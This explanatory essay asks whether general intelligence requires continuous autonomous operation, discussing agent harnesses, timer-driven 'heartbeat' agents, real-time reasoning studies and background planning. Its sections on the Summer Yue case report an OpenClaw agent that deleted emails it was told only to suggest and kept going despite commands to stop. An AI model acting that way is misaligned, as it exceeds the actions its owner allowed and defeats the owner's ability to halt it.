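# Whether general intelligence requires continuous autonomous operation, and what this means for tests of AGI

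## What "continuous autonomous operation" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. Definitions differ on whether such a system must act on its own. Some writers hold that it must keep running, learning, planning and acting without waiting for anyone to ask. Most AI models run only when a person or a program calls them, return an output, and stop.

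If general intelligence requires continuous autonomous operation, a test made up of separate questions could not establish that a system is an AGI, however hard the questions, and testers would have to let the system run for weeks. Otherwise, a system that only answers when asked might qualify. The phrase "continuous autonomous operation" covers several properties that people rarely distinguish, and engineers can supply some of them far more easily than others.

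### Models, requests and agents

A model is a trained neural network. It consists of a large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. In training, developers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Developers can train it further, which is called fine-tuning, but the model doesn't do this itself. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, *y* = LM(*c*), where *c* is the context (text, images or video) and *y* is the output. Nothing in this function carries over from one use to the next, so what happened yesterday affects today's *y* only if somebody puts it into *c*.

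A request is a single use of the model. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model then produces output tokens one at a time until the answer is complete, and computation ends. The context window is the largest number of tokens that one request can involve. Input and output both count towards it, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent.

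A chatbot can pick up a conversation where it left off because the program on the user's side sends the entire conversation again with every new message. Mason (2026) writes in *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* that the layer that runs the model holds no persistent state between calls. That is a little too strong, because providers cache partial computations for text they have already processed. In the 857 working sessions that Mason logged, 93.5% of the input tokens came from such a cache. But a cache only saves time and money, since the same text sent afresh would lead to the same answer. OpenAI's interface also lets a program point to an earlier response instead of resending it. According to Bolin, Codex doesn't use that option, mainly to keep every request self-contained and to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to store their data. The lack of stored state between calls is therefore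 partly a choice made for convenience and privacy, and not just a consequence of how the models work.

To get longer work done, engineers wrap the model in a program called a harness, or scaffolding. *Harness Engineering* (2026) gives the usual equation, agent = model + harness, and defines the harness as everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition with four requirements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. This definition sets no minimum running time, and it doesn't require learning, because it treats a harness as engineering around a model that leaves the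 weights unchanged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes considerable autonomy in its definition of an agent, which can make plans, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight.

Suppose the owner of an inbox asks an assistant to go through the mail and suggest what to delete. The harness puts together a context containing standing instructions, a description of the available tools (list messages, open one, archive, delete) and the owner's request, and sends it to the model. The model probably responds first with a tool call, say, to list the fifty newest messages. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the context, and sends the whole text back to the model, which may then call a tool to open one of the messages. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the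 owner with a list of suggestions. The loop then ends, and nothing runs until the owner writes again. Bolin notes that a single turn of this kind could involve hundreds of tool calls. Each is a separate request, and the text that the harness carries from one to the next joins them into one piece of work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this arrangement as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where an LLM is a large language model.

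A large inbox will overflow the context window. The common remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the conversation so far, then starts a new context from the summary. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later. Another remedy is to have the model write notes to a file outside the window and reload them when needed.

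In February 2026 this went wrong for Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, to a small test inbox, where it behaved well for weeks, and then moved it to her real one. She told it to suggest deletions and wait for approval, but it started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that it deleted the whole inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. In a follow-up reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue blamed compaction, saying that the real inbox was too big and the summary left out her instruction. Another user suspected that the agent's files still contained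 instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one.

The system in this case kept going very well, but it had not retained a piece of information it needed, and perhaps it also took more initiative than its owner wanted. A single scale of "autonomy" from low to high can't represent a case like this.

### nostalgebraist's list

The fullest early statement of what continuous operation might involve comes from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, who in 2022 listed things that any AGI should be able to do:

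- operate over spans that are very long next to the rate at which its senses deliver data, such as months or years of video at some 30 frames a second;
- recall particular experiences from long ago when they bear on the present;
- keep or discard knowledge and skills in a way that serves its goals, so that whatever it loses is unlikely to be missed;
- reinterpret something that happened years ago in the light of evidence from the past hour;
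- update its model of the world as it goes, so that after learning that a war has ended it acts accordingly in every setting;
- make such changes to itself stably, with hardly any large losses of knowledge or ability;
- keep the wider situation in view during a task, and so not lose track of the world outside a video game while playing it;
- hold its high-level goals steady across settings, without taking a move to a different-looking room for a new assignment.

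nostalgebraist proposed to call the cluster "autonomy", while doubting both the name and how closely the items belong together. The doubt was sound. Most of the list concerns memory and learning. No item demands that the system compute without a break. On the contrary, nostalgebraist allows for regular downtime in which the system goes offline to retrain, comparing it to human sleep, so long as each second of running costs less than a second of downtime. A system that was off for 49% of its life could pass. The video game does call for a modest kind of initiative, because the system must at least sometimes break off and switch tasks when its larger goals require it. Where those goals come from, the list leaves open.

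In the same text, nostalgebraist responded to critics of machine learning who sometimes cited the lack of autonomy as a flaw in the models of the day. nostalgebraist called this closer to a category mistake, which is the error of judging a thing by a standard that does not apply to things of its kind. The models were GPT-3, which produced text, and DALL-E 2, which produced pictures. Developers had trained them to reproduce a fixed distribution of human-made examples, not to hold a goal for a month, and had deployed them so that nothing carried over between requests, which made holding such a goal impossible. Critics therefore cannot count the absence of autonomy as a failed attempt at it, nor can enthusiasts count better text and pictures as progress towards it. nostalgebraist left open whether autonomy would need very different methods, which would put AGI further off, or only some simple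 tricks that nobody had bothered to try.

That describes the models of 2022. Harnesses now supply a good part of what was missing. According to Anthropic, when its model Claude plays the video game *Pokémon*, the harness feeds it its earlier notes after each context reset, and it continues training sequences that last for hours. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement of more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests. It also cites Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small vending business in an office for a month, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. The first attempt went badly, and a second went much better.

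The 2022 remark about category mistakes therefore still applies to the bare function *y* = LM(*c*), which retains nothing between calls, but no longer to a model together with its harness. We can sensibly ask whether such a system keeps to its instructions through a long job, and the one in Yue's inbox did not. That failure is an ordinary engineering fault, though it belongs to the whole system and not obviously to the model. Pan and colleagues showed how much the harness can matter by giving one small model, GPT-5.4 mini, the command-line tasks of a test called Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 36.0% inside a harness that an automatic optimiser had built using a different model, and 57.3% inside the Codex program when given the same strategy as plain written instructions.

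### Five properties

Osmani separates three things that engineers mean by "long-running": reasoning over many dependent steps, a process that keeps running for hours or days, and an agent whose identity and memory outlast any one task. A somewhat finer division into five meanings helps with the question of general intelligence.

Background computation is computation a system does between inputs, when nobody has asked for anything. Requests made within a task do not count, even if there are hundreds of them, because the system is still working on what somebody asked for. Most agents do no background computation. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal pattern as a response followed by dormancy. It adds that even assistants reputed to be always on, such as OpenClaw, act largely on schedules and routines that their users set up. The paper's own system, ProAct,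 does compute in the background. After each exchange, it predicts what the user is likely to need next, estimates which of those needs are worth the effort, and searches for material on them. It then presents the result, holds it for a later reply, or files it silently.

Retained state is information kept from earlier steps that affects later ones. One can test for it by giving the same new input to two copies of a system that differ only in their past and seeing whether their outputs differ by more than chance. A system doesn't need to keep running to retain state. Osmani describes agents that pause for hours to wait for a person's approval, with their reasoning, working memory and pending action intact. They use no computing power while they wait, then resume in under a second.

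Learning during operation is a lasting gain in knowledge or skill from experience after deployment. It requires retained state, but retained state alone is not enough. An assistant with a perfect log of last year's mail can answer questions about that mail and still be no better at sorting than on its first day. A tester would look for improvement on new cases of the same kind. The definition leaves open whether the gain is stored in changed weights or in notes that the harness puts back into the context, because much of the dispute about learning is over whether notes are enough.

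Initiative means starting an action or adopting a goal without being told to, and the two are very different. An assistant that drafts a reply its owner never requested has started an action, but it still serves a goal the owner plainly has. It would come closer to adopting a goal if it decided that its owner reads too many newsletters and began cancelling them. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) covers only the milder kind of initiative, which it calls proactivity and defines as behaviour that anticipates a user's needs without an explicit request. It grades proactivity by how far the agent goes before involving the user: the agent may prepare material and hold it back, suggest something for review, or act without asking.

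Unaided duration is how long a system can work towards a goal without human help. It is a quantity, while the other four are closer to yes-or-no matters, and it makes sense only relative to a kind of work. It is easy to confuse the time a machine runs with the time the same work would take a person. The 30 hours of coding in Osmani's example are machine time. The research organisation METR publishes a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The two measures can differ greatly, because a fast system might finish a person's working day in twenty minutes.

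Initiative and background computation are the two properties people most often confuse, because the image of an assistant working at night involves both. Oh and colleagues separate them in their design scheme. One dimension is what triggers the search for useful work: a user's request, an outside event, or a review the agent starts itself. Another is when the processing takes place, during the user's active hours or between them. These dimensions vary independently. An assistant answering a question about Thursday's meeting may point out that the owner's flight leaves before the meeting ends. This is initiative, though all the computing happened during a request. A program that re-indexes old mail every night computes in the background but shows no initiative, because its designers fixed the routine in advance.

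### Cases that pull them apart

Four cases show how little the properties depend on one another. The entries describe each case in its plainest form.

| Case | Background computation | Retained state | Learning during operation | Initiative | Unaided duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person under general anaesthesia | No thinking, although the brain stays active | Yes | Little or none | None | None |
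| A server process that never stops | Yes, housekeeping | Yes, logs and settings | None | None | Years, on a fixed routine |
| A frozen model run in a loop for a month | None needed | Whatever the harness keeps | None in the weights, perhaps some in notes | None needed | A month |
| An assistant that remembers everything but never speaks first | None | Complete | Possible | None | Perhaps a single reply |

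A patient under general anaesthesia makes no plans, pursues no goals and learns almost nothing, yet nobody thinks the patient loses general intelligence and regains it on waking. The natural description is that the patient keeps the capacity but temporarily cannot use it. If this is right, a gap in operation does not by itself count against a machine's having general intelligence. A defender of the requirement can reply that anaesthesia interrupts a life that otherwise runs continuously, whereas a prompted model is normally stopped. This reply has some force, but it replaces the demand for continuous operation with a demand for unaided duration, meaning that the system must be able to carry on for a long time when nothing prevents it. A system that is inactive between tasks may meet that demand.

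Many programs run for long periods without being intelligent. A web server may run unattended for years, writing logs and tidying its files between visitors, yet no one regards it as a step towards AGI. A claim about how long a system has run should therefore also specify the task, because spending a year on a routine that calls for no judgement is a different achievement from running an office shop for a month.

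Running a frozen model in a loop is close to everyday practice. Osmani describes a popular version, the Ralph loop, which is little more than a short script. It takes the next unfinished item from a task list, builds a prompt from the item and the stored notes, calls the agent, runs tests on the result, records what happened, updates the list and starts again. The agent starts each round with no memory of the last, so continuity comes from the files on disk. Such a system can run unaided for a long time, even though its weights never change and it has no goal beyond the task list a person wrote. If the script wiped the notes every midnight, the system might still run for a month, but it would never have more than a day's worth of state.

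Research systems already come close to the last case. Hu and colleagues review several designs that give a language model lasting memory and find that they are still reactive. MemoryBank, for instance, writes layered daily summaries and lets old material fade along a forgetting curve modelled on human memory, but it runs only on demand. A person with excellent recall who spoke only when addressed would seem reserved, but hardly anyone would think they lacked general intelligence. However, that person still thinks while silent, so the comparison doesn't show whether a system that doesn't think between requests could be generally intelligent.

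### Four senses of "required"

People who say that general intelligence "requires" one of these properties may mean any of four things. An argument can establish one without establishing the others, and none of the arguments about continuous operation supports all four.

They may mean that the property is required by definition, so that a system without it is not an AGI, whatever else it can do. Castelfranchi's *Autonomy for AGI*, a short commentary on cognitive architectures, leans towards this view in endorsing autonomy as "a key concept for general intelligent systems", though a key concept may be something less than a necessary condition. Claims about definitions have to be tested against cases. The anaesthetised patient is evidence against including uninterrupted thinking in the definition, and people with amnesia raise the same issue for learning. Anyone can still stipulate that the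 property is required, but the claim is then true by stipulation and gives no information about what systems without the property can do.

A second, practical meaning is that a system could perhaps be generally intelligent without the property in principle, but nobody can get the abilities without it in practice. This is an empirical claim, and one working counterexample would refute it. The practical argument is strong for retained state. Ten years of mail will not fit into one context window, so an assistant that has to use all of it must keep some information from one request to the next. But it does not follow that anything has to run between the owner's messages.

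A tester may also need to see a system operate continuously. Yue's agent worked without trouble for weeks in a small inbox but failed in a large one, where the volume of mail triggered compaction. Her trial was long enough but missed the fault because the test inbox never filled the context window. A tester who wants to know whether a system keeps its instructions through a long job therefore has good reason to require both a long job and a crowded context. The long test is evidence of this ability rather than part of it, just as a driving test is evidence that someone can drive. If some other kind of evidence were equally good, the long test would be unnecessary.

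Lastly, continuous autonomous operation may be what makes a system worth paying for. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system which is 95% accurate on single steps becomes chaotic over a workflow of twenty. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the system succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power). An owner who must check everything gains little from an agent that works overnight, so how long a system can work unaided matters a great deal commercially. Background computation also has some measured value. In simulated conversations, ProAct brought users to their goal in 14.8% fewer turns than a version that only reacted. But Oh and colleagues stress that this kind of help doesn't require a better model, since the same model is using time that would otherwise be wasted. Such a gain is a reason to buy the system with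 background computation, but not a reason to think the model inside has become more intelligent.

More initiative does not always make an assistant more useful. In a study with 30 people, Oh and colleagues found that participants often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help prepared in their off-hours even when it needed correcting. Trust dropped sharply after the assistant misjudged once how far it should go without asking, although its work was correct.

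## Whether a prompted system can do what a continuously running one does

There is a short argument that a prompted system, which computes only in response to requests, can do the same things as a continuously running one if it has somewhere to store its state and a timer to trigger it. Without these, it would probably miss whatever a continuously running system does between requests.

### The equivalence argument

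The argument has four premises:

1. Any digital process consists of separate steps. A processor changes its memory in time with a clock, and nothing between two ticks affects the result.
2. What happens in a step depends only on what the process has stored and on what has come in from outside.
3. A timer can start each step.
4. A model, together with storage and some ordinary software, can carry out the step.

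If all four hold, a model with storage and a timer can reproduce an agent that never stops. In symbols, each step is

(*s*ₜ, *y*ₜ) = *f*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *t* numbers the steps. The input *x*ₜ is whatever has arrived since the previous step, such as new mail or the result of a tool call. The state *s*ₜ₋₁ is everything the process has kept from its past. The rule *f* turns these two into an output *y*ₜ, which may be a message, an action or nothing at all, and a new state *s*ₜ. Models usually pick their words partly at random, and the random numbers then count as part of the input.

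If two systems have the same *f*, the same starting state and the same inputs, their outputs will never differ, even if one goes straight from each step to the next and the other switches off for an hour in between. The first step leaves them in the same state, so the second step does too, and so on. Laptops rely on this when somebody closes the lid. The machine keeps its memory, stops, and later resumes every program where it left off.

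The fourth premise is easy to grant when the running agent is itself a model in a harness, because *f* is then just a request plus some bookkeeping. For other kinds of agent it needs a proof, which *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) provides. Schuurmans used Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A small program fetched a prompt from memory, sent it to the model, stored the values that the reply assigned to variables, and fetched the next prompt. The Turing machine had only 15 internal states and two symbols, so Schuurmans could check the model's answer to every prompt that could arise. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the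 result to Gemini 1.5 Pro without a separate memory. The model's own growing output serves as the memory instead.

These proofs rule out the worry that a prompted system lacks some kind of computation that a continuously running one has, but they establish less about intelligence than they might seem to. In such a simulation, the model acts as a processor, and someone would have to write the whole agent as a program for it to run. Any cheap processor with enough memory could run that program just as well and far faster. The interesting comparison is between two systems built on the same model, one of which pauses.

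### Agents on a timer

OpenClaw, the agent program that deleted Summer Yue's email, works much as the argument describes. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than three million monthly users by late April 2026. A single process runs continuously on the owner's machine, but the model inside it does not. The agent's information about its work and character is in plain text files, which the program loads into the model's context at startup.

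OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that lets the agent act when nobody has written to it. The documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the same defaults. At each heartbeat, the harness sends the model a standing prompt to read a short checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it. The checklist might include scanning the inbox for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with an agreed code word and the harness silently drops the reply. Owners can give each item its own interval, such as 30 minutes for mail and two hours for the calendar. The harness saves the time of each item's last run, so the schedule survives a restart, and it skips the model call when no item is due.

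This setup has every part of the formula: the files and saved times are the state, the new mail is the input, and the timer starts the step. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) proposes a scheduler with the same form, except that each beat selects a mental activity, such as reflection or planning, even when no outside task is waiting. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) accordingly treats the passivity of language models as their engineers' choice, not as evidence that machines cannot initiate action. It is a separate question whether an agent on a timer starts its own actions or the person who set the timer does.

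The argument also applies to steps much shorter than half an hour. Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a model that listens, watches and speaks at the same time, and can interrupt a speaker who makes a mistake. The software splits the conversation into 200-millisecond pieces and sends each one to the server as a separate request, though the system seems to the user to run without a break. The server adds each piece to a sequence kept in the memory of its graphics chips, and a second model does any slow reasoning in the background. OpenClaw's half-hour heartbeat interval is 9,000 times as long as one of these steps. It would be hard to name a length between the two at which prompting becomes continuous operation.

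### What gets lost between steps

A model builds up a lot of internal activity while it works, and a text file seems a poor record of it. Sekatskaya argues that the model's attention mechanism carries beliefs and intentions from each word to the next within one session, but that an agent would need a memory designed to carry them across sessions.

This loss is avoidable for today's typical models. When a model's weights are fixed, the tokens so far determine its internal activity, so a harness that saves every token, including the model's private reasoning, can recreate that activity by having the model read them again. The result may differ very slightly, because chips can add numbers in a different order when the model reads text than when it writes it, which changes the rounding errors. Thinking Machines removed this difference in its own system with software that slows the system by less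 than 5%. If a future model had internal activity that its tokens did not determine, the harness would have to save the numbers that make up that activity, which would take more storage but would be no different in principle.

Real agents perform worse because their harnesses don't save everything. Harnesses summarise old text to make room, as happened to Yue's instruction. Some discard the model's reasoning after each step, which also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The equivalence argument assumes that the complete state is saved, so it doesn't apply to a system that keeps only a summary.

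A related difficulty is that the context window is finite, so one request can take in only part of a large saved state. Schuurmans's construction gets round this by reading a single memory cell at a time, and an ordinary harness does it by searching its files. But a harness searches only if something prompts it to. TriggerBench tests whether an agent remembers unprompted to act on a stored instruction, such as a condition to watch for. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that performance on this test gets severely worse as the context grows. This is a serious weakness in agents meant to look after things by themselves, but it isn't an argument for continuous operation, because a model that never stopped would have the same window and would also have to decide what to look up.

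As a critic may point out, a prompted system gets some of its ability from its storage and timer rather than from the model. Schuurmans notes that a language model which reads inputs of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, and so cannot run every program. But a continuously running agent also needs memory and a control loop, so the fair comparison is between the two whole systems. How much of the ability comes from the model is a separate question for both systems.

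### The price of waiting

The proof that the two systems never differ assumes that they receive the same inputs. In the real world, a pause changes the inputs because mail keeps arriving and cars keep moving during it. How much this matters depends on how long the pause lasts.

Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and events arrive at random times. An event waits 15 minutes on average before the agent sees it. If the agent must handle each event within 10 minutes, it meets the deadline only for events that arrive in the last 10 minutes before a wake-up, which is one in three. With an interval of *T* minutes and a deadline of *D* minutes, the mean delay is *T*/2 and the chance of meeting the deadline is *D*/*T*, or 100% if *T* is no longer than *D*. These figures assume that the model responds instantly. If it needs two minutes, the event must arrive in the last 8 minutes before a wake-up,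 and the chance falls to 27%.

There are 48 half-hours in a day, and each wake-up costs something even if nothing has happened. OpenClaw's documentation puts a heartbeat at roughly 100,000 tokens when the harness sends the whole conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 when it starts a fresh session. From these figures one can work out the daily bill:

| Interval | Wake-ups a day | Mean delay | Caught within 10 minutes | Tokens a day, full history | Tokens a day, fresh session |
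|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 24 | 30 minutes | 17% | 2.4 million | 48,000–120,000 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes | 33% | 4.8 million | 96,000–240,000 |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 5 minutes | 100% | 14.4 million | 288,000–720,000 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | 30 seconds | 100% | 144 million | 2.9–7.2 million |

Halving the delay between wake-ups doubles their number. Moving to a fresh session saves far more tokens than any reasonable change of interval, but the agent loses fidelity because it wakes without the conversation.

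Waking a model at fixed intervals is also crude. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions that one coding harness gives a model for choosing when to wake. Under these instructions, the model should not keep checking on work that will wake it when finished. It should also avoid checking every 60 seconds on an outside job that takes about eight minutes, because that would mean going through the cached context eight times.

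A better arrangement is for a program that uses little compute to monitor events and start the model when it is needed. OpenClaw allows this, since an outside event can trigger a heartbeat immediately. *HiMe* (2026) tests the idea on a health assistant that follows data from wearable devices. The model turns what the user wants into a simple statistical condition, ordinary software checks that condition continuously, and the model runs again only when the condition is met. This used 49 to 121 times fewer tokens than running the same analysis on a fixed schedule. Qwen3-8b found 89% of the anomalies that the experimenters had planted in the data when it used triggers, and 69% on the schedule. Two larger models did somewhat worse with triggers than on the schedule, with Gemma-4-26b dropping from 57% to 43%. Those rates count only cases where a trigger fired, so they may overstate how well the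 method works.

The watcher can also be a small trained network. One described in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) takes about 11 milliseconds per event, compared with 40 to 3,927 milliseconds for language models. It is also more accurate, though still far from reliable. Given one event that calls for action and one that doesn't, it ranks them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model.

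These designs need a timer or a watcher that runs all the time, which a defender of continuous operation might call a concession. But running constantly is no more a sign of intelligence in a statistical check on somebody's heart rate than it is in a web server.

### When the world moves while the model thinks

Frequent wake-ups do not help if the model has not finished responding to the previous one. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, studied this with three games that continue whether or not the player has moved. The player crosses lanes of traffic in Freeway, collects food that soon vanishes in Snake, and prepares soup with a scripted partner in Overcooked. Each game advanced one step whenever the model had produced a set number of tokens, from 32,000 under the lightest time pressure to 4,000 under the heaviest. If the model had not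 chosen a move by then, the game applied a default, such as carrying straight on.

The experimenters compared three agents built from DeepSeek models. The agents played 32 games in each setting, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. A reactive agent chose a move within every step. A planning agent reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out its plan. The third, AgileThinker, ran two models in parallel. One planned at length, while the other read the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game and made a move in time.

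The planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 under the lightest time pressure to 0.05 under the heaviest, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The planning agent often reasoned well about a position that was already out of date. In one game of Snake, it steered into a wall because the snake had moved while it was planning. The reactive agent always answered in time but looked only a short way ahead. Its score dropped from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's dropped from 0.88 to 0.50.

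Measuring time in tokens instead of seconds makes the results independent of hardware. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with a game step every six minutes. The planning agent scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00 in the three games, compared with 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 for AgileThinker. Six minutes is a slow pace for a game, but the models produced only about 21 tokens a second. Faster hardware would have let the same agents handle a faster game.

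*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) separates speed from ability more cleanly. It gave models tasks in a simulated smartphone whose clock kept running while they generated text. A typical time-sensitive task was to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody had answered after three minutes. When the same tasks were run with the same harness but without counting generation time, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting went from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 had therefore failed about a third of the tasks only because it was too slow. With generation time counted, it did better at its minimal reasoning setting, completing 5.2% of the time-sensitive tasks, even though it was much weaker at ordinary instructions in that setting. Slowness was only part of the problem, since both of these 2025 models still failed most of the tasks when generation time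 wasn't counted.

Training can remove much of a prompted system's handicap in real-time tasks. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Frogger and Snake in several ways and tested it on variants it had not practised. In the Frogger test, the frog had to cross the road and come back. A version trained in games that paused while it thought won 49.2% of the time when the traffic moved every 400 tokens and never when it moved every 50. It made no errors of logic, and every loss came from a car hitting the frog while the model was still thinking. A version that had to answer within each interval fell from 97.2% to 24.2% because it chose moves based on poor reasoning. The experimenters' own version fell only from 94.6% to 69.3%.

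The model was trained against a running clock, with the game sped up gradually and each new view of the road inserted into the model's context while it was still reasoning. In terms of the equivalence argument, inserting the new view shortens the steps, because new input arrives every 50 tokens and the model need not finish an answer first. In Snake, at the slower pace of 200 tokens, this change alone raised the score on the practised games from 0.56 to 0.94. At 50 tokens it added only 0.05, and most of the remaining improvement came from speeding the game up gradually. The study covers one small model in two simple games, so it shows that training can reduce the problem but not how far.

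### What the equivalence settles

In principle, stopping between steps does not prevent a prompted system from having any particular ability, as long as it saves its full state and receives the next input soon enough. Anyone who still defines general intelligence as requiring continuous operation would have to hold that pauses count against a system even when they don't affect anything it does.

Whether a particular system achieves the equivalence in practice depends on its speed, its cost and how faithfully it keeps its state, all of which have to be measured against a particular job. A 15-minute delay is harmless for most email but would be fatal when driving. Continuous computation doesn't guarantee a timely response either. The planning agent in the games reasoned for long stretches without a break when it needed to look at the board again.

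## Whether planning must go on in the background

*Retiring “AGI”*, an essay by a researcher whose laboratory studies human-like machine minds, objects that a system that stops between requests makes no use of the time in between, whereas people do much of their thinking when no one is asking them for anything. In a sensory deprivation tank, where there is almost nothing to see, hear or feel, "you would still have thoughts; an LLM would not". The essay acknowledges that models now reason at length before they answer, but argues that this reasoning still starts only with a prompt, consists of tokens instead of silent simulation, and leaves no workspace that survives until the next prompt.

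Of these complaints, only the one about needing a prompt concerns background computation. A harness can supply a lasting workspace, and a system could think silently or in words whether it runs continuously or only on request. The tank example, taken literally, is also easy to answer, since a loop that feeds a model its own output will keep it producing text with no outside input. It is harder to say whether that text would be useful.

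The objection can be tested if it is a claim about ability, that a system can do some tasks only if it computes between inputs. The test uses two copies of a system with the same stored information. One works through an idle period while the other is off, and then both get the same question. If the copy that worked does better with equal time to answer, the idle work was useful. The other copy then gets as much extra time after the question as the first had before it. If it catches up, the idle work only moved the thinking earlier. If it still does worse, planning in the background contributes something that planning on demand cannot.

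### Planning ahead and planning on the spot

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers distinguish two ways for an agent to plan with a world model, which is its record or estimate of what each action leads to. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to gradually improve its choices across many situations before it meets any particular one. In decision-time planning, the agent starts planning when it reaches a situation, chooses one action, and usually discards the intermediate results. A chess program does this when it searches dozens of moves ahead from the current position.

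Background planning suits an agent that must respond quickly, because the agent can look up a result it already has. Decision-time planning concentrates effort where it is needed. In one racetrack problem used for teaching, a car can reach 9,115 combinations of position and speed, but only 599 of them occur on any optimal drive, so an agent that prepared equally for all 9,115 would waste most of its work.

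The classic example of background planning is Dyna, which Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. A simple version, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each estimating how much future reward follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. It repeats four steps:

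1. Act. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. It then observes the reward *r* and the new state *s*′.
2. Update the value. The agent changes *Q*(*s*, *a*) by α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)], where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. The bracket compares what the agent has just found out with its old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.
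3. Update the world model. The agent records that *a* in *s* led to *r* and *s*′.
4. Rehearse. The agent picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, both at random, looks up the recorded outcome, and applies the update from step 2 as if the event had just happened again. It does this *n* times before it acts again.

The standard demonstration uses a maze with 47 open squares, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. The first trip takes about 1,700 moves however many steps the agent rehearses, because every value is zero until it finds the goal, and rehearsing zeros changes nothing. After that trip, an agent that doesn't rehearse has learned a value only for the last move, 0.1. On a later trip the move before it gets 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095, so knowledge of the route extends back towards the start by about one square per trip.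 Rehearsal spreads the same knowledge through the maze while the agent is still wandering near the start. Averaged over 30 runs, the agent took about 25 trips to reach near-optimal performance with no rehearsal, about five with 5 rehearsed steps per real step, and three with 50.

This is a large effect, but the experiment measures the number of trips through the maze, not the amount of computation. With 50 rehearsed steps, the agent makes 51 updates per move instead of one. The maze also doesn't change while the agent rehearses, so the agent isn't penalized for the time rehearsal takes. The comparison is a little unfair because the agent without rehearsal passes values back only one step at a time, a limitation that better methods avoid. The experiment does show that a world model can replace a lot of experience. It gives no reason to consult the model in advance, since an agent that kept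 the same records and searched them afresh at each square could find the same route.

Rehearsal can even do harm. In another maze, a shorter route opened after 3,000 steps, and the Dyna-Q agent never switched to it. Its world model contained no shortcut, so the more it rehearsed, the less likely it was to step off its usual path and find one. Adding a bonus to the simulated reward for actions the agent had not tried for a long time solved the problem by making it explore. A person in a tank can similarly work out consequences of what they already know but cannot find out that something outside has changed.

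### Preparing before the question arrives

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the two-copies test on language models. They split each problem into a context *c* and a question *q*. During the idle period, the model received only the context and drew inferences that might help later, rewriting its notes up to ten times. This produced a new context *c*′, which replaced *c* when the model later received the question.

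One of their competition problems shows how much a solver can do before seeing the question. Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack of *n*, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From these rules alone, a solver can work out that Bob can force a win exactly when *n* leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by 5. The question is for how many values of *n* up to 2024 Bob can force a win, so the solver only has to count them, which gives 809.

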